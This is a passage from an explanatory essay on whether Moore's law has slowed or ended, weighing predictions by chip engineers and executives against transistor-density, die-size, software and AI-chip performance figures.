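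Mark Bohr, who led much of Intel's work on manufacturing processes, summed up the optimists' view when he said that "the end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away" and added that it was still ten years away (quoted in The Chip Letter). People repeat the remark as a joke about failed predictions, but it also describes how far ahead chip engineers can see. Moore said in 2005 that he could see only a decade or so ahead. Borkar told The Register (2011) that he was very confident of ten more years, and that after that it was "hazy".

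If engineers can see about ten years ahead, any end to progress will seem at least ten years away until it is closer than that. A horizon that shrank from ten years to eight and then to six would suggest that the end was approaching. So far it hasn't shrunk, since imec's latest roadmap runs to 2041, but the planned rate of improvement has fallen to about one doubling of density every seven years.

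*Intel's Bohr sees at least 10 more years of scaling* (McGrath, 2012) reported that Bohr saw a clear path into the 2020s, and TechRadar quoted him as confident that Intel would find solutions for 7 nm and 5 nm. He was right that the industry would keep shrinking transistors for ten years, but TSMC reached the 5 nm node in 2020 while Intel was still struggling with earlier ones. Borkar was less accurate in expecting ten more years of Moore's law, because the doubling time lengthened during that decade.

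Selective memory can explain why sceptics have such a bad reputation, but the predictions that density would stop growing by 2010, 2014, 2020 or 2021 were all wrong.

### The case that the slowdown is real but hidden

Some computer scientists think the predicted slowdown has already happened. David Patterson told a conference in 2018 that Moore's law was over and that chips were "a factor of 15 behind" its projection, according to IEEE Spectrum's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018). A factor of 15 is almost four missed doublings, or about eight years of progress. Hennessy adds in his slides that the fall in cost per transistor has slowed even more than the growth in density, because factories have become so expensive.

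Patterson's factor depends on using Intel's processors. If the 2,300 transistors of the Intel 4004 of 1971 had doubled every two years, a chip would have had 109 billion by 2022. Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion, short by a factor of only 1.4. But the H100 is about 68 times as large as the 4004 (about 12 square millimetres). The larger area accounts for six of the 25 doublings in transistor count between the two chips. This comparison supports Patterson's wider argument better than his factor does, because very large chips have hidden a slowdown in density.

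Specialised design and better software can also hide a slowdown. Charles Leiserson of MIT and his colleagues wrote a program to multiply two matrices in Python, a slow programming language. They then moved it to a faster language, ran it on all the processor's cores, rearranged its use of memory and used instructions that work on many numbers at once. These changes made it more than 62,000 times faster, which is about 16 doublings, or 32 years of Moore's law, without a new chip. Few programs have this much room for improvement, and each gain can be made only once.

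The main objection to calling the slowdown "hidden" is that buyers benefit from a faster chip whatever made it faster. Performance per dollar for AI chips has kept growing by 30% a year or more, even with the number format fixed, so the word can make real progress sound like an illusion. It is fair only if the other sources of growth are running out. Some are, such as shorter number formats and larger dies, but the evidence is much less clear for others, such as better ways of moving data.

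Patterson himself expected specialised chips to more than make up for the slowdown. According to O'Reilly, he predicted in 2018 that chips and supercomputers for machine learning would improve faster than Moore's 1965 rate of one doubling a year. Eight years at that rate would be a 256-fold gain, but Nvidia's chips became 21 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic between 2017 and 2025, or about 125 times faster if the newer chip uses 4-bit numbers. Supercomputers can improve faster than chips only because their owners add more chips.

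The heads of chip companies are less reliable sources, because each has something to sell. For decades Intel's main advantage was its own factories, and its leaders defended Moore's law the longest. According to PC Gamer's *Intel CEO Brian Krzanich says Moore's Law is alive and well*, Krzanich made that claim while the company was struggling to move from 14 nm to 10 nm. Nvidia sells chips that it designs and TSMC manufactures, and Huang's claim that the law is dead helps justify higher prices for new ones.

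Gelsinger used the same phrase as Krzanich but later conceded in a talk at MIT that the doubling now took closer to three years, according to Tom's Hardware. At that pace transistor counts grow 10-fold in a decade, or 26% a year, instead of 32-fold.
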